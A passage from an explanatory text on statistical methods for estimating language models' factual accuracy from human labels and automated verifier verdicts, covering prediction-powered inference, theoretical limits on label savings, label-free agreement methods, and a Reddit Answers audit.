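A researcher who has 400 human labels for the right model can combine them with the verifier's verdicts in a better way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the share of unlabelled claims that the verifier accepts, then subtract the amount by which it overstated accuracy on the labelled ones. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the verifier accepts claim $i$ and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be 1 if people found the claim true and 0 if not. With $N$ unlabelled claims and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

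$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (f_i - y_i).$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 9,000 of 10,000 unlabelled claims. People check another 400 and find that 333 are true and 67 are false. The verifier accepts 326 of the true claims and 33 of the false ones, or 359 in all. That is 26 more than the number of true claims, or 6.5% of 400, so the estimated share of claims that are true is $90\% - 6.5\% = 83.5\%$.

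The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the verifier's error and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its verdicts. In this example it comes to 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the 400 labels alone. To reach 3.1 points without the verifier, people would have to check about 560 claims.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the verifier's accuracy. Even if it accepts half of the model's false claims, the human labels make it possible to correct for this, so the estimate remains right on average, though with a wider margin of error. The method requires that the labelled claims come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, and that nobody has trained or adjusted the verifier on those labels. Its simplest version is the difference estimator, long used in survey sampling.

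A bad enough verifier can make the margin of error wider than it would be with the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the verdicts by a weight $\lambda$, where 0 means ignoring the verifier and 1 gives the original method. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, so the researcher can look for the weight that gives the smallest margin.

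The table gives the expected margins, in percentage points, for a model that is 83% accurate, with 400 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled claims. Both verifiers accept 98% of true claims.

| Method | Verifier rejects 50% of false claims | Verifier rejects 95% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 | 1.7 |
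| The same, with the best weight | 3.0 | 1.6 |

With the weaker verifier, Rogan and Gladen's formula does worse than ignoring the verifier. The formula uses the 400 labels only to measure $s$ and $c$, and its estimate of $c$ comes from about 67 false claims. This result is consistent with simulations by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, in which weighted prediction-powered inference outperformed the formula most when the judge was poor.

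### How much labelling a verifier can save

The stronger verifier in the table improves the estimate more than a thousand extra human labels would. But Dorner and colleagues proved that a verifier no more accurate than the model it checks can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error, however many verdicts it gives.

The theorem has several assumptions. Each claim is either true or false, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it. The researcher draws the labelled claims uniformly at random and wants an estimate that is right on average. The verifier judges at least half of the claims correctly, but its accuracy is no higher than the model's.

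The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that gives the smallest variance any unbiased estimate can have with given data. Here the unknowns are $\pi$, $s$ and $c$, and the bound turns out to equal the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight. No cleverer unbiased correction can therefore do better with the same data. Even with unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth at most

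$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the truth. In the second part, Dorner and colleagues search all the values of $\pi$, $s$ and $c$ that the assumptions allow, and find that $\rho^2$ never exceeds one half. Each label is then worth at most two.

If 950 of a model's 1,000 claims are true, a program that accepts every claim is right 950 times without checking anything. A verifier that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 50 mistakes too. With exactly 50 mistakes, it is most useful if it rejects all 50 false claims and wrongly rejects 50 true ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, $\rho^2$ is about 0.47, and each label is worth about 1.9 labels used without the verifier. This best-case value approaches two as the model gets closer to perfect.

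Most verifiers fall well short of the best case. A verifier that accepted 95% of this model's claims at random would give the right accuracy and agree with the truth 90.5% of the time, but it would save no labels, because its verdicts contain no information about which claims are true. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The weaker verifier in the table judges about 90% of claims correctly, which is higher than the 83% accuracy of the model it checks, yet with its help each label is worth only about 1.5 labels without it.

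The limit rises as the verifier becomes more accurate than the model. If the verifier makes a quarter as many mistakes, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where judging is much easier than answering. Some fact-checking is like this. A verifier with a library record only has to read the year, while the model had to recall it. For an obscure claim with little evidence online, the verifier may have no such advantage. Researchers need human labels to find out which case applies to their study.

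### What agreement reveals without labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate error rates from the verdicts alone. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that does this when several observers judge the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. Like the truth-discovery programs described earlier, it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each observer's error rates.

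The method assumes that the verifiers make errors independently of one another, both on true claims and on false ones. Three verifiers can give eight patterns of verdicts on a claim, from all accepting to all rejecting. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data provide seven separate numbers. The seven unknowns are the model's accuracy and two error rates for each verifier. If the independence assumption holds and every verifier is better than chance, only one solution fits.

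Without independence, the unknowns include how often each pattern occurs among true claims and among false ones, which makes 15 unknowns and still only seven numbers to estimate them from. Dawid and Skene's method gets around this by treating all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy. If three verifiers are copies of one another, they always agree, and the method can estimate their accuracy at 100%.

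Other statistics that need no labels have a similar problem. Zhu computed a common measure of a test's internal consistency from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and got 0.5223. The correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the set of answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68. Using labels, Zhu found that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

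### Two verifiers on Reddit

An audit of Reddit Answers, a search feature that combines users' comments into one written reply, shows how little can be learned from two verifiers alone. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) split some of the feature's replies into 2,000 claims and checked whether Reddit comments supported each one. The evidence included the comments that the reply quoted or listed and the eight most similar other comments from the same discussions. A supported claim could still be false, because comments can be false.

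MiniCheck, the small specialised verifier, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The true rate could be below 8.7% or above 31.1%, because both verifiers can wrongly flag the same supported claim or miss the same unsupported one.

Even if the two verifiers were independent, their verdicts would fit very different rates. Both scenarios below reproduce the audit's figures, apart from rounding.

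| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really unsupported | 9% | 30% |
| Unsupported claims that MiniCheck flags | 97% | 90% |
| Supported claims that MiniCheck flags | 22% | 2.5% |
| Unsupported claims that GPT-4o mini flags | 93% | 32% |
| Supported claims that GPT-4o mini flags | 3% | 2% |

In the first scenario, MiniCheck raises too many false alarms, and in the second, GPT-4o mini misses most of the problems. The range is even wider if the verifiers may also make some of the same errors. Goyal and colleagues therefore conclude that they can't determine the true rate from their measurements. They are more confident that replies about finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims, because both verifiers produced that result. But this comparison could also be misleading if financial claims are harder for both to verify.

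MiniCheck's published accuracy, a 77.4% average of $s$ and $c$ on a standard benchmark, doesn't determine the unsupported share either. If both rates were 77.4% on Reddit's claims, Rogan and Gladen's formula would put the share at 11%. If $s$ were 90% and $c$ 64.8%, which gives the same average, the share would be 34%. Nobody knows whether either pair applies to paraphrased Reddit comments.

People could resolve this by checking a few hundred of the 2,000 claims, but they would have to include some of the 1,378 that neither verifier flagged. If only 3% of the unflagged claims were unsupported, they would add two percentage points to the overall rate, and rechecking only the flagged claims would miss them.

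### Whether a model ever makes a mistake

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector shown only true statements will in general fail. Their theorem is about whether a model ever errs, which is much harder to establish than how often it errs, so it does not rule out estimating an error rate.

Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and a model outputs every whole number. A detector given confirmation that the numbers up to 1,000 are true can't determine whether the model is always right or wrong about everything above 1,000. Confirming more numbers leaves the same uncertainty about those above the highest one confirmed.

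Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting errors in this sense is exactly as hard as working out the whole truth from examples. Anyone with a working detector could apply it to each possible version of the truth, as if that version were a model's output, and choose the first version that contains all the examples so far and in which the detector finds no errors. This choice would eventually be right. Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 had already shown that learning the truth from true examples alone is possible only in rather special cases.

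When the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, it waits for one that the model would produce. If the model makes any error, that error will eventually turn up, because the theorem assumes that every possible statement appears sooner or later with a correct label. These labelled statements amount to a complete record of the facts, delivered one statement at a time, and under premise 3 nobody has such a record. The theorem also sets no deadline, so when the detector has found no error, there is no way to tell whether it has waited long enough.

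Both theorems also leave out prompts and assume that the examples contain no mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make their negative result stronger, since detection should be even harder in practice. But they also make the positive result less useful, and leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

In practice, as in theory, checking examples can't prove that a model never errs, but a sample can put a likely upper limit on its error rate. If 300 randomly chosen claims are all true, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a model that was wrong 1% of the time would pass all 300 checks only about 5% of the time. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that only have to determine whether errors exceed some threshold. A correctly labelled random sample of the claims a model writes already answers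 that question for those claims, to within a margin of error. Researchers also need labelled errors in practice, as they do in theory, because they can't measure $c$ without some claims known to be false.

### Wrong labels and claims nobody can settle

All these estimates depend on the accuracy of the human labels, and people miss errors too. If the checkers' error rates are known, perhaps from tests with planted errors, Rogan and Gladen's formula can correct for them as well. Suppose people accept 92% of a model's claims, and tests with planted errors show that they accept every true claim but catch only 60% of false ones. The model's estimated accuracy is then $(0.92 + 0.60 - 1)/0.60 \approx 87\%$. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones.

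Some claims in a random sample will have no obtainable evidence, like the mayor's apology over the garden fence. Suppose that, of 400 claims, people find 320 true and 48 false and can't settle the other 32. As with LLMpedia's unsettled claims, we can then only give a range for the sample's accuracy, from 80% if all 32 are false to 88% if all are true. Allowing for sampling error at each end widens the range to 76–91%.

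A larger sample would shrink the sampling error but not the eight-point gap, because about 8% of the new claims would also be impossible to settle. A verifier can't close the gap either, since nobody can measure its error rates on claims whose truth is unknown.
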